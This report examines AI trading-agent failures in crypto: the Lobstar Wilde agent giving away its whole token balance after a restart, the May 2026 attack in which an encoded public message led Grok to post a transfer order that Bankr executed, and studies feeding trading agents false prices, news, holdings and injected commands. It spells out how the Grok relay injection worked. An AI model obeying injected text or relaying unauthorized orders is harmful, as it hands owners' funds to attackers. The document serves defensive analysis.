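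Strangers soon created, unasked, a memecoin (a token that people trade mainly as a joke or a bet on publicity) and named it LOBSTAR after the agent. They gave the agent's wallet 5% of the supply and directed trading fees to it. When someone on X begged for money, the agent would usually buy a few hundred dollars of LOBSTAR, send them the tokens and post a mocking comment.

On the morning of 22 February, Pash found that the agent had been idle for more than six hours. He could not revive the session, so he started a new one and told the agent to read its old conversations. Within minutes it was behaving as before. Then an X user called treasure David wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL, about $320, for treatment. The agent bought the tokens, checked its balance and sent the entire balance.

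Pash learned of the transfer when people began tagging him on X. He first suspected prompt injection but concluded there had been none. The message openly asked for a small gift, and the agent was already making such gifts. The machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* attributes the transfer to a misreading of the request. The agent's own post suggests otherwise, since the agent wrote that it had meant to send four dollars but had sent its entire holdings. Four dollars was not the right amount either, but the agent had evidently treated the request as one for a small sum.

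### What the restart erased

Pash describes three layers of memory in OpenClaw. The restart affected them differently:

| Layer | What it held | After the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Messages, tool calls and their results, including balances | No longer in the model's prompt |
| Files on disk | Personality, instructions, long-term notes and daily notes | Loaded into the new session |
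| Search index | A way to look up those files by meaning | Still usable, but limited to what the files contained |

The agent had learned of the 5% gift through the conversation and never wrote it to a file. The new session therefore began with the agent's personality and instructions but no record that its wallet already held tens of millions of LOBSTAR.

OpenClaw had a step for saving such facts. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation nears the limit, OpenClaw replaces older messages with a summary, a process called compaction. Just before compaction, OpenClaw runs a memory flush, which prompts the model to write anything important to disk.

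The session failed before it reached that point. It contained a tool call whose name exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit. OpenClaw sent the conversation with every request, so the provider rejected each request before it reached the model. Pash tried to start compaction by hand and got the same error, because compaction needs the model to write a summary. The only way to get the agent running again was to start a new session, and OpenClaw had no flush for sessions that crash.

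Pash was using an old version of OpenClaw and says a later one apparently fixed the bug. Conversations also disappear from the prompt during normal operation. By default, a new session starts each day with the first message after 4 a.m., according to OpenClaw's documentation on sessions. Even compaction that works can drop a balance. OpenClaw's *Compaction* warns that older details may leave the model's context when a summary fails its quality checks. OpenClaw says newer versions copy useful material from daily notes into long-term memory, but this doesn't help if the agent never noted the balance.

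After the restart, the agent read the old conversation, which was still saved as a file. It recovered its habit of giving tokens away from that file, but not the state of its wallet. Pash had judged the recovery by the agent's behavior, which he found indistinguishable from that of the version that had crashed. He couldn't tell from its conversational style whether it had an accurate record of what it owned.

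Better notes would have helped, but notes are not a safe source for a wallet's balance, because anyone can send tokens to the wallet at any time. The current balance was available on the blockchain throughout, and the agent needed to check it before buying as well as afterwards.

### The missing subtraction

The number of tokens bought is a difference between two balances:

tokens bought = balance after the purchase − balance before the purchase

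Godbole (2026), in *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile*, reports that the agent posted a record of the transfer showing a value of $441,788. ForkLog puts the number of tokens at 52.439 million, which makes the price about $0.0084 each. At that price, $300 buys roughly 35,600 tokens. The calculation should have looked like this, with the balance before the purchase worked out from the other two figures:

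52,439,000 − 52,403,400 = 35,600

The agent used only the 52,439,000 figure, which would have been correct if the wallet had held no LOBSTAR before the purchase. Because the wallet already held some, the agent sent nearly 1,500 times what it had bought.

Pash lists checking a balance before and after a transaction among the protections for people who build agents. Ordinary code can do this more reliably than an instruction in the prompt, which the model may not follow. The function that buys the tokens can read both balances and return the difference, so the model never has to infer the amount bought from a total.

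Subtracting the earlier balance from the later one overstates the purchase if a stranger sends tokens to the wallet between the two readings. Code can avoid this error by taking the amount from the record of the purchase transaction, which shows how many tokens the exchange sent.

### A decimal error as the rival explanation

ForkLog reports a different explanation from an X user called Branch, who suggested that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but misread a raw response from an API (an interface programs use to exchange data) and sent 52.439 million. Such errors are easy to make because blockchains usually store token amounts as whole numbers of a very small unit, which software has to divide by a power of ten to get the familiar figure.

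The theory's main support is that 52,439 tokens would have been worth $442 at the price above, or $250 at the lower price that some reports imply, and the $320 request falls between the two. This is weak evidence, because the same match would appear with any wallet worth roughly a thousand times the request, whatever had caused the transfer.

The theory also doesn't easily explain why the agent sent its entire balance, because an amount with a misplaced decimal point would have matched the balance only by coincidence. According to Pash, the agent sent everything because it mistook its balance for the purchase, which it meant to give away in full. Pash also had access to the agent and its sessions, and his description of the restart agrees with OpenClaw's documentation.

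Pash doesn't explain, though, why the agent accepted the implied price as plausible. If $300 had bought 52 million tokens, each would have cost about $0.000006, roughly 1/1,500 of the market price. The model may never have compared the two prices. Or it may have misread the balance as 52,439, a believable amount for $300, and then sent the full balance, in which case both explanations would be partly right. Pash quotes the error message that ended the old session, but not the balance the agent received or the transfer command it issued, which could show what happened.

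Which safeguard would have worked depends on which mistake the agent made. Subtracting the balances catches an agent that mistakes its total for its purchase, but not one that uses the wrong unit. If the software misreads both balances by a factor of a thousand, the difference is wrong by the same factor. A check on the dollar value of the transfer would catch either mistake if it took the amount from the final transaction rather than from the model.

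Some X users speculated that the episode was a publicity stunt. Godbole quotes one who pointed out that the recipient quickly sold the tokens and moved the money to a wallet that already held $50,000. An ordinary trader might do the same, and nothing in the reports links that wallet to Pash. Publicity raised the token's price and the fees that the agent's wallet earned, which was a motive for a stunt but isn't evidence that anyone planned one.

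### $450,000 on paper and $40,000 in cash

Pash deposited $50,000. He says the agent sent tokens worth roughly $450,000, close to the $441,788 in the transfer record. The recipient reportedly sold them for about $40,000. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* says he sold within about fifteen minutes.

Reports give different paper values for the tokens at the moment of the transfer. SolanaFloor gives $441,000. ForkLog and *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User* (Oramas, 2026) give $250,000 and say that the tokens later rose above $420,000 as the story spread. The agent's own post also mentioned a quarter of a million dollars. Some websites value past transfers at the current price, which may account for the higher figure, but the reports don't explain how they calculated their values.

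Paper value is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens. As with the agent treasuries described earlier, selling a large holding of a thinly traded token brings in less than that. The formula x × y = k shows how much less. If someone sells d tokens into a pool that already holds T of them, then, ignoring fees:

cash received = paper value ÷ (1 + d/T)

If all of the recipient's sales went through one such pool, it would have had to hold about 5.2 million LOBSTAR, a tenth of what he was selling, and about $44,000 worth of SOL to turn a paper value of $441,788 into $40,000. The $250,000 figure gives about 10 million LOBSTAR and $48,000 worth of SOL. The sales may have gone through several pools, so these are only rough estimates, but they show why the cash was so far below the paper value. A seller can't take more out of a pool than the other side of it contains, so with $44,000 there,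 no quick sale could have raised $450,000.

Measuring the loss by the cash from a hurried sale can understate it, because someone who sold slowly, while new buyers kept arriving, could have received more. By the time SolanaFloor published its article, the same number of tokens had a paper value of almost $550,000, though they were no easier to turn into cash all at once.

Pash reports that the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day. Attention to the mistake had increased trading in LOBSTAR, and each trade paid a fee to the agent's wallet. The agent had no way to reverse its error, and another operator could not count on a similar windfall.

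### Why the deposit did not cap the loss

Pash put $50,000 into his agent's wallet, and that was the most he could lose of his own money, provided the agent could not borrow. The agent could also spend whatever other people sent to the wallet, with or without his consent. It gave away assets with a paper value about nine times his deposit, and whatever remained of the deposit was still at risk.

In cash terms, however, the recipient's $40,000 was less than Pash had put in. The amount was this low because buyers had little SOL available, not because anything limited the agent. If strangers had given the wallet 5% of a widely traded token, or sent it a dollar-linked one, the paper value and the cash value would have been almost the same.

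An operator who wants a fixed maximum loss therefore has to limit what can leave the wallet, or regularly move unexpected assets out of the agent's reach. For example, a $500 cap on each transfer would have blocked this one, even at the price the recipient obtained, while allowing the agent's usual gifts. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), which proposes a way to insure against agents' mistakes, uses the case to argue that if the payment record is detailed enough, an insurer can check whether a transfer broke a cap without establishing what the agent intended.

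Pash had set out to build an agent with few restrictions. In a post that SolanaFloor summarizes, he advised developers to shape an agent's personality and desires instead of telling it what not to do. A developer can follow that advice and still set a cap in the wallet's code, since the cap doesn't require telling the model anything.

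## Grok and Bankr, May 2026: public messages lead to a transfer

On 4 May 2026, a stranger got Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, to post a payment instruction in a public reply. Bankr, a trading service that takes orders in plain language, treated the reply as an order from the owner of Grok's wallet and sent the stranger 3 billion DRB tokens, worth about $150,000 to $200,000 according to reports. This was a deliberate attack, whereas Lobstar Wilde's operator found no sign of prompt injection in that agent's mistake. The attack on Grok and Bankr passed through two language models run by different companies.

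### A wallet that came with the account

Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with its bot, @bankrbot. Grok's wallet dates from March 2025. According to *From Terminal to Timeline* (2025), by Privy, which supplies Bankr's wallets, someone asked Grok about tokens on the Base blockchain, and Grok's answer led Bankr's bot to create a wallet for Grok and launch a token, DRB (DebtReliefBot), supposedly to help pay off the US national debt. Less than a month later, mleejr wrote in *Grok’s Million Dollar Moment is Loading* that the wallet had earned almost $1 million.

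BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes a statement from Bankr that whoever controls an X account controls its wallet, and that Bankr "doesn't custody it or hold keys." According to Privy, however, the wallets are on servers, users never handle a key, and Bankr's bot has delegated power to execute transactions for them. Bankr may never have stored the key to Grok's wallet, but it could have transactions signed with that key, which is also enough to empty a wallet.

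Tying a wallet to an X account works reasonably well when a person writes the posts, but a language model writes Grok's replies to strangers. Bankr's founder, who posts as 0xDeployer, said no one at xAI administered the wallet. Under Bankr's rule, anyone who could get Grok to post the right sentence could spend the wallet's funds.

### From a public reply to a signed transfer

CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* gives the fullest reconstruction of the attack. The attacker posted a message on X containing an encoded payment instruction. Grok decoded it and replied in plain English, including the tag that calls Bankr's bot. The bot treated the reply as a command and sent the tokens.

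The original message was deleted, so CryptoSlate relied on other people's posts about it. Accounts differ on what it asked for. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* says the user asked Grok to translate the message and relay it to the bot, while BeInCrypto says the message told Grok to authorize the transfer. Grok could affect the wallet only by posting text, so its role was the same in both versions.

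Bankr's bot was working as designed when it acted on a public reply. According to a help page from Manifold, a platform where artists sell digital editions, collectors can buy a work by replying to a post that tags the bot, even if the reply itself doesn't mention it. Bankr uses a language model to turn such requests into transactions. When a person writes the request, they have in effect approved the trade. Nobody approved the request from Grok's account, so here Bankr acted as a trading agent in the full sense, although no model had assessed selling or sending DRB as a good idea.

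According to 0xDeployer, an earlier version of Bankr's software ignored all replies from Grok to stop one language model from passing injected instructions to another. The developers left this block out when they rewrote the software, then added a stricter one after the attack.

Bankr also pointed wallet owners to optional controls. Owners can restrict API keys, the credentials that other programs use to call Bankr, and limit the internet addresses from which those keys work. Neither control would have helped on 4 May, because the order came through X. A setting that stops the bot from acting on an account's X replies would have helped, but Grok's wallet had no administrator to turn it on.

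### The membership token

Several accounts say the attack depended on a Bankr Club membership NFT (non-fungible token), a unique token that can serve as a collectible or a pass. According to BeInCrypto, the attacker gave one to Grok's wallet, and the token activated the wallet's full transfer functions. CryptoSlate says instead that the attacker identified the token in the wallet before the attack.

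Both versions may be true, since an attacker could send a token and then confirm that it had arrived. The gift version has less support than the number of articles suggests. *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* cites an X user for the token's role, and the AI Incident Database qualifies the gift with "reportedly." Base records the sender and time of every token transfer, so the token's history should settle whether the attacker sent it.

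The token's role is less certain. Bankr's support page, in a version from after the attack, says that the original Club NFTs are collectibles and "do not grant membership." Users now have to pay for a subscription. HivemindOS's *Bankr Documentation*, a third-party copy of Bankr's manual from about the same time, says that the bot silently ignores requests on X from people who aren't members. Neither page gives the rules in force on 4 May. If the bot already ignored non-members that day and the NFT still counted as membership, Bankr would have ignored Grok's replies without the token. If the NFT no longer counted, the wallet must have had its access for some other reason, and the reports are wrong about the token.

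Anyone can send tokens to a wallet, so a service that bases a wallet's permissions on its contents lets outsiders change those permissions. This is mostly harmless for a human member, who still decides whether to use the new options. Grok's wallet, however, acted on text that strangers could influence. If the token in this case was a gift and did widen the wallet's permissions, those strangers would have gained use of the new permissions.

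Checking the data for accuracy would not have helped, because the wallet did hold the token. Lobstar Wilde had also received an unrequested gift, which increased the amount it could give away by mistake. If the membership token was such a gift, it had a larger effect, because it changed which actions the agent could take. A service can avoid this by requiring the owner to activate any new permission separately, so that holding the token is not enough. If the token had been in Grok's wallet all along, the weakness was an old permission that no one had reviewed.

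### What the attacker took and returned

BeInCrypto values the transfer at both $150,000 and $174,000, and CryptoSlate gives $155,000 to $200,000. The machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* gives $150,000 to $200,000. At these values, each DRB token was worth between $0.00005 and $0.000067. As with Lobstar Wilde's tokens, these are paper values. The attacker quickly moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them, but the reports don't give the proceeds.

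0xDeployer said that 80% of the funds had come back. That would be $120,000 to $160,000 at the reported values, leaving $30,000 to $40,000 outstanding. The amount returned could be smaller if he meant 80% of the proceeds of a hurried sale.

Some reports describe what the attacker kept as an informal bug bounty, a reward for finding a security flaw. The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, called the transfer theft. It said the attacker offered to return 80% only after community members had obtained his personal details. If so, the recovery depended on identifying him, which victims can't count on being able to do. It was also unclear who was entitled to bargain with him. Bankr said it would discuss the remaining 20% with the DRB community, although by its own account the wallet belonged to whoever controlled Grok's X account.

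### The breach of 14 wallets

On 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 of its wallets. It halted swaps, transfers and token launches and promised to reimburse all losses. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* reports that some users lost as much as $150,000 from a single wallet and that no one had confirmed the total. The Merkle puts the total at at least $170,000. Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, found three addresses linked to the attacker that together held $440,000, though some of that money may have come from elsewhere.

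Bankr promised updates, but no final report on the cause has surfaced. There are two main explanations, and neither is proven.

The first explanation is that the attacker again manipulated the link between Grok and Bankr. Yu proposed this on 20 May in a post that The Merkle reproduces. In the Chinese text of the post, he says the explanation came from a reply by @bankrbot itself. That account posts both company announcements and the bot's automatic answers, so the reply may have been a language model's guess, perhaps based on the attack two weeks earlier. The Cryptonomist (2026) and Bitcoinist repeat Yu's explanation, as does the incident database of his company, SlowMist, so they add little independent support. SlowMist and The Merkle also describe encoded messages like the one used on 4 May, so they may have merged the two incidents.

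This explanation also doesn't show how the attacker could have emptied 14 wallets. According to Bankr, a reply from Grok's account controls only Grok's wallet. To empty the others in the same way, the attacker would have had to make their accounts post orders, or make Bankr attribute Grok's replies to those accounts. None of the reports describes either method. Bankr had also strengthened its block on Grok after the first attack.

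The second explanation is that the custody service failed, and someone obtained the wallets' keys, or the ability to sign with them, from the systems that manage them. Austen Allred, an entrepreneur whose wallet lost its ether but kept its memecoins, said there was no sign that anyone else had logged in to his Bankr account. Bitcoinist takes this to suggest that the attacker reached the private keys another way. Bankr told victims to abandon their wallets and set up new ones on a clean device. That is the right advice after a key leaks, but a careful company might also give it before knowing the cause, and Bankr warned that users' computers and phones might contain malware. The reports offer no direct evidence of a fault at Privy or Bankr.

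If the attacker had the keys, they could sign transactions without the bot, so better rules about which messages the bot obeys would not have protected anyone. The 4 May attack is therefore much better evidence about the risks of passing orders between agents.

### Why a filter on Grok cannot approve a payment

CryptoSlate suggests, among other measures, filtering text that resembles a command out of Grok's replies. This would make the attack harder, but a filter works only from the text, and an unauthorized order can have the same wording as a legitimate one. An instruction to send 3 billion DRB to a given address is proper if the wallet's owner gives it. On 4 May it was improper because nobody entitled to spend the money had agreed, and a filter could not detect that from the wording. xAI, which would have to run the filter, also had no role in managing the wallet.

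A filter at Bankr's end has a similar limitation. According to the HivemindOS copy of its manual, Bankr screens every transaction for prompt injection before anything is signed. The manual was written after the attack, so it doesn't show whether this screening was in place on 4 May. Grok's reply reached Bankr as a clear, ordinary order with no trace of the encoding. A filter with access to the earlier messages might have detected the trick, but it would still have been estimating whether someone had deceived Grok instead of checking whether the owner had approved the payment.

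Bankr checked that the order came from the account that owned the wallet. That check is authentication, which establishes who sent a message, whereas authorization determines whether the sender may make a particular payment. Relying on authentication is reasonable when an account's owner writes every post. It is a weak safeguard for Grok, because strangers could influence what the account posted, and Bankr's earlier block shows that its developers knew this. Blocking Grok again deals with the known case, but any other account that has a Bankr wallet and answers strangers automatically could create the same problem.

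To authorize payments separately, a service needs a record of what the owner has agreed to, called a mandate, and must check each payment against it. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026), a formal analysis of payments by agents, requires everything that a signed instruction lets other people do to fall within the mandate. The paper proves that an instruction can pass this test only if it restricts the recipient, the total amount and the time of execution.

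Suppose an owner gives a mandate to pay one supplier up to $100 this week. If the signed instruction doesn't fix the recipient, someone can redirect the money. If it limits each payment to $100 but not the total, someone may be able to collect repeatedly. If it never expires, someone can still use it next month.

The order on 4 May named a recipient and an amount, and Bankr executed it at once. The order was specific enough to compare with a mandate, but there is no sign that Bankr had one. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* applies an insurer's check to Lobstar Wilde's transfer. The same check would work here, however the attacker persuaded the agent, and a wallet service could run it before signing. In a small experiment in *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026), two language models proposed a deposit to a fake service, and a list of approved recipients stopped it. Model-based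 judges allowed the same deposit in a scripted version.

The messages that a mandate limits must also be unable to change it. If a public reply could raise the spending limit, an attacker could raise it with one message and request the transfer with a second. Changes to the mandate therefore have to go through a separate channel, such as a login that only the owner can use, and so do permissions that come with a token. Grok's wallet would first have needed someone to take responsibility as its owner.

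All this takes away some of the convenience of Bankr, which lets users trade from their X feed without opening a wallet. A service could keep part of that convenience by carrying out small trades within the mandate based on a reply alone and holding larger ones until the owner confirms them elsewhere.

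## Experiments that give trading agents false data

The attack on Grok and Bankr got a trading agent to carry out an order. An attacker can instead falsify the information an agent trades on. Researchers have tried this with false prices, false news, correct numbers presented misleadingly, and false records of what the agent owns.

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tampered with several parts of two stock-trading agents. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) compared false news with injected commands. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents and ran a smaller news test. *Market Signal Injection* (Lee and Park, 2026) changed how market data was presented to agents that set prices.

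| What was false | Test | Models | Market | Decisions | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices and social posts | Yan and colleagues | Not named | US stocks | Three days of trading | No return on true prices given |
| News and indicators | Wang and Saxena, news test | GPT-4o-mini and five others | 15 US stocks | About 10,000 | Same agent without the false item |
| News | Wang and Saxena, review | Three small 2026 models | US stocks | 972, plus 2,430 on real hoaxes | Same prices without a headline |
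| Presentation | Lee and Park | 12 | Simulated price-setting | 300 rounds, usually five runs per condition | Same market, unaltered prompt |
| Instructions, trade records and holdings | Yan and colleagues | Not named | US stocks | One month of trading | Same agent, untampered |

None of these tests used DeFi, so applying their results to DeFi agents is an inference. A vendor blog claims that AI agents lost $45 million to poisoned feeds in early 2026, but the claim could not be traced to a named protocol, a transaction or a post-mortem, so it is not reliable evidence of real losses.

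### False prices

Yan and colleagues replayed the October 2025 prices of about 100 large US companies. Each agent started with $5,000 and paid no trading fees. For the price test, they replaced the service that gave one agent its prices and social media posts. The replacement supplied false prices and false posts that supported them.

On 22 October, the false feed showed Microsoft down 61% at $200 and Apple down 60% at $100. The agent treated the drops as a buying opportunity and spent $1,900 on five Microsoft shares and nine Apple shares. The next day the feed showed Microsoft at $520.54 and Apple at $258.45, and the agent sold everything for an apparent profit of about $3,029. On the third day it made no trades and reported that it still held the Apple shares.

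The profit depended on the false prices. The reported percentages imply that the shares had cost about $513 and $250 before the fake crash. At those prices, the same purchase would have cost about $4,800, but the agent had only $2,639 in cash. The test covered one agent over three days, which is too little to estimate how often agents would react this way or how much they would lose.

In DeFi, the effect of a false price would depend on whether the protocol uses it or only the agent does. The lending contracts at Moonwell and Aave used the wrong prices, so liquidations settled at those prices. If only the agent's feed is wrong, an automated market maker still trades at the pool's price. A minimum output amount set in the transaction then gives some protection, but only if the false price makes the agent expect more tokens than the pool would return.

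Suppose ether really costs 2,000 USDC, and an agent spends 10,000 USDC in a pool deep enough that its order hardly moves the price. Its software sets the minimum 5% below the amount the agent expects:

- If the feed shows 1,000 USDC, the agent expects 10 ETH and requires at least 9.5. The pool offers about 5, so the swap reverts.
- If the feed shows 4,000 USDC, the agent expects 2.5 ETH and requires only 2.375. The swap goes through, and a sandwich attacker can push the price up until the agent receives just 2.375 ETH, worth 4,750 USDC.

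### False news

The main agent in Wang and Saxena's news test used GPT-4o-mini, a low-cost OpenAI model. It received prices, technical indicators and news about a stock, then chose whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares to trade. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the added text changed the action or the number of shares. They repeated 150 decisions with no added text, and none changed, so random variation does not explain the results.

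False information changed the trading decision in 62% of 3,750 runs. Concrete claims changed it most often, in 79% of runs, while vague statements about sentiment did so in 51%. Two short false items changed every decision on all 15 stocks. One reported that the company's chief executive had been arrested, and the other that its finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue.

These figures measure how readily the agent acts on unverified claims. They don't show that it reasons badly, since selling would often be sensible if the chief executive really had been arrested.

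The wording seemed to matter a great deal. The arrest story's success rate fell from 100% to 0% when the researchers removed its named source or urgent phrasing. But this comparison used one stock and five runs per version, so it is weak evidence for a general rule. The agent usually checked which company a story was about, since stories naming a different company changed only 7% of decisions.

Stronger models resisted some attacks. GPT-4o ignored fake indicator panels that contradicted the real indicators in its prompt, but the two most effective news items still changed 93% of its decisions. GPT-5, a reasoning model, changed its decision in 45% of runs across five strong attacks.

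Most of these tests placed the false text under a label marking it as adversarial. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when the text was labeled, but did so 46% of the time when the same text appeared as an ordinary headline. Three other models changed theirs in 60% to 72% of the unlabeled runs. The tests used the 12 items that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini, so a typical false story would probably change fewer decisions.

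In their review, Wang and Saxena tested newer models, each managing 300 shares. GPT-5.6 Luna never traded without a headline, but it sold in 77% of cases after seeing an unsourced headline about a government accounting investigation. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time they saw that headline. Each sale covered all or nearly all of the shares.

The models also received hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three, including Luna, sold everything on the fake press release that cost the company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 2000. But Luna chose to hold in 318 of 324 decisions on two other hoaxes, about explosions at the White House and the Pentagon, and usually responded that the report needed confirmation.

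Gemini often declined to sell on the White House hoax because it recognized the 2013 original. It sold in 28% of cases when the text named Barack Obama, as the original had, and in 96% when the text said "the President" instead. Most of its refusals mentioned the 2013 hoax or called the report a hoax. A test that reuses famous hoaxes can therefore overstate how often a model would reject a new hoax.

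### How much false news costs

False news can change the direction of an agent's trades, but whether those trades lose money depends on how prices then move. Wang and Saxena replayed two months of prices for six stocks to an agent that had $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. Repeated false good news left the agent $1,309 better off on average than in the run without false news, mostly because one stock rose sharply. Repeated false bad news left it $309 worse off.

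Yan and colleagues found a larger effect in one of their agents, which chose its own tools and steps. Over the month, it returned 7.81% without news, 11.59% with genuine news and 5.26% with fake news.

The second agent in *TradeTrap* followed a fixed sequence of steps and returned 5.83% when given fake news. The paper calls this close to the clean baseline, but elsewhere it gives clean returns of 0.91% and 0.99% for this type of agent. It reports no run of this agent with genuine news, so it has no comparison to support the claim that the fixed sequence reduced the attack's effect.

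### Do trading agents resist injected commands?

Wang and Saxena found that injected commands changed only 14% of decisions, while false information changed 62%. They argue that a trading policy gives the model a goal, which it keeps pursuing even when a message tells it to ignore its instructions. False news doesn't conflict with that goal, because trading on news is part of the policy.

The agent's resistance to commands varied by stock. Commands never changed its decision on four of the 15 stocks but succeeded more than half the time on two others, Amazon and Nebius. A quarter of the commands tried to misuse tools that the agent didn't have. Excluding those, the success rate rises to 16%.

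The commands were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can try new wording when the first attempt fails. The review lists success rates of 11% to 30% on three leading models for commands hidden in outside content. With adaptive attacks, the rates were 63% for GPT-5.4 and 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. Those tests did not involve trading, but they suggest that 14% is not a safe upper limit. The unlabeled test used only false news, so it doesn't show how well commands would work without the warning label.

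An attacker who can edit the agent's instructions has a further advantage, though a stranger posting news normally cannot do this. When Yan and colleagues reversed the directional cues in their agents' prompts, the first agent's return fell from 7.81% to 0.89% and its trades rose from 47 to 391.

A fixed command in a news feed was less effective than a false story against this agent, but this does not establish general resistance to such commands. It also provides little evidence about a service like Bankr, whose agent was built to follow orders.

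A filter for commands would miss the false stories because they contain no command. Filtering the stories themselves is difficult, as it is with Grok's replies, because a true report of an arrest and a false one can have the same wording, so a rule that blocks one is likely to block the other. Removing urgent wording or source names would also remove them from genuine reports.

### Correct numbers in a different form

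Lee and Park kept the market's numbers the same and changed how they appeared. In their simulation, two or three sellers each used a language model to set a price every round, and customers responded according to a fixed formula. In one seller's prompt, the researchers rewrote rivals' prices (as "147 cents" instead of "1.47," for example), reordered the sellers, or added a sentence of commentary. They measured the result with an index of the sellers' average profit:

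index = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A value of 0 means sellers earned what they would under normal competition, and 1 means they earned as much as a monopoly would. A negative value means they earned less than they would under normal competition.

Commentary had the largest effect. A sentence about stagnating conditions and weakening demand lowered the index from 0.61 to −1.88 with GPT-4o and from 0.72 to −0.41 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Demand in the simulation never weakened, so the sentence is closer to false news than to a change of format. Three neutral sentences had much smaller effects on the three models that received them.

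The evidence on formatting is weaker. Writing prices as words barely affected GPT-4o. For the small model Llama-8B, format changes raised the index by an average of 1.28. But that model's average index was −1.19 in one set of runs without manipulation and 0.79 in another, a difference of 1.98, which is larger than the apparent effect of formatting.

A DeFi agent's trades would not produce the same profits or losses as this simulated price-setting. A developer can still take an easy precaution based on the result by having ordinary code put all prices in one format and keep market commentary out of the part of the prompt that contains them.

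### False memories and false holdings

Yan and colleagues inserted invented trades into the files that two trading agents used to recall their holdings. The first agent's return fell from 7.81% to 1.88%, and the second's fell from 0.99% to −0.17%.

In another test, the researchers left the files unchanged but falsified the answer when an agent checked how much of a stock it held. The first agent always saw a holding of zero, so it kept buying. Its return didn't reveal the fault, rising to 9.83% because the market went up, but at one point 63% of its portfolio was in a single stock.

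The second agent's data always showed a positive holding, so it kept selling shares it no longer owned. The simulation allowed short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and loses money if the price rises. The price rose, and the agent lost about 61% of its $5,000.

That loss could not happen on a decentralized exchange with a wallet that can't borrow, because a sale of tokens the wallet doesn't hold would revert. The repeated buying could still happen there until the wallet ran out of money. Code that reads the balance from the blockchain before each trade would prevent both errors if its connection to the blockchain is sound. This check would not protect records kept elsewhere, such as the reasons for a trade or the owner's instructions.

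The evidence closest to DeFi comes from work by Patlan and colleagues, cited in Wang and Saxena's review, in which false context in a widely used agent framework led blockchain agents to make unauthorized transfers. The review gives no success rate for the attack.

### Markets move before the agent decides

Market prices can change within milliseconds. Wang and Saxena timed TradingAgents, a popular open-source design in which several models discuss a trade before one decides. The median decision took more than 240 seconds in the fastest configuration. The review lists under 0.1 seconds for conventional algorithmic trading and about 10 seconds as typical for daily trading.

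The White House hoax of 2013 cut the value of US stocks by an estimated $136 billion within three minutes. An agent that needs four minutes to decide would have finished at least a minute after the fall. Four minutes is about 20 blocks on Ethereum, and the liquidations at Aave ended within half that time, so a TradingAgents system that began deciding when the pricing error appeared would have acted too late.

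A single call to a small model is much quicker, which is one reason Wang and Saxena used that design in their news test. That call may still be too slow to compete with a bot that places its transaction in the same block as the price update.

Faster decisions can also make a crash worse. The review simulated a stock market with agents that followed the responses it had measured in its models. Without the agents, a large sale lowered the price by 9.2%. With 400 agents following DeepSeek's pattern, which included selling after falls, the same sale lowered it by 17.3%. The fall reached 35.9% when the agents decided every 60 seconds instead of every 240. These figures depend on the simulated market's depth and on agents behaving alike. A later experiment with real funds examined whether agents do behave alike.

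A simple rule outside the model helped by freezing new orders for ten minutes after a sudden fall. It brought the decline back to 9.2% without waiting for a model to respond. It also raised false alarms, freezing trading an average of 0.6 times per calm hour with 400 DeepSeek agents. None of the 15 papers in the review describes a halt that works without the model. A DeFi agent with such a rule would stop making new trades, but others could still liquidate its loans.

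### What data checks can catch

Checking the data's age would not have caught the false prices in *TradeTrap*, because they were presented as current. A range check could have caught them, since a 20% limit on daily changes would reject a 61% fall. But that limit would also stop the agent during a real crash of that size, and it would miss an error as small as Aave's.

Lee and Park tested limits on the agent's output instead of its input. Prices had to cover the seller's cost, stay between $1.00 and $2.50, and change by no more than 15% per round. With these limits, the index under the stagnation message was still −1.60 in the GPT-4o market. With Claude Haiku 4.5 it was −1.09, worse than without the limits. The limits prevented extreme prices but still allowed poor ones. Deleting the commentary worked better, bringing the index to 0.08 with GPT-4o and 0.59 with Haiku.

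Provenance checks verify where information came from and whether it changed on the way. A digital signature could expose a forged price message, but it can't show that the signer had the right price. Similarly, checking the source's name probably wouldn't have caught any of the four news hoaxes in the review, which came through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a commercial press release service. None of the 15 reviewed papers records the source of each item or requires a second source before a trade.

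If a post says that a lending service has lost its deposits, code can check the claim by reading the contract's balances on the blockchain. Rumors about a chief executive's arrest, a regulator or a company's finances are harder to check because the blockchain has no such record for them.

The usual advice for prices is to compare independent sources. Suppose two feeds, run by different companies, both take the price of ether from the same exchange pool. A large order moves that pool from 2,000 to 2,420 USDC, as in the earlier example, and both feeds now report 2,420. An agent that stops trading when the feeds differ by more than 2% keeps trading because they match. If it adds a third feed from another exchange that still shows 2,000, the median is still 2,420, because the shared pool supplies two of the three prices.

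If two feeds each fail 1% of the time, independently of each other, both are wrong at once 0.01% of the time (1% × 1%). If every failure comes from an exchange that supplies both feeds, both are wrong 1% of the time, and the second feed adds no protection. A developer therefore has to trace each feed back to the markets where trades take place. A token that trades in only one pool has no independent market price to check against.

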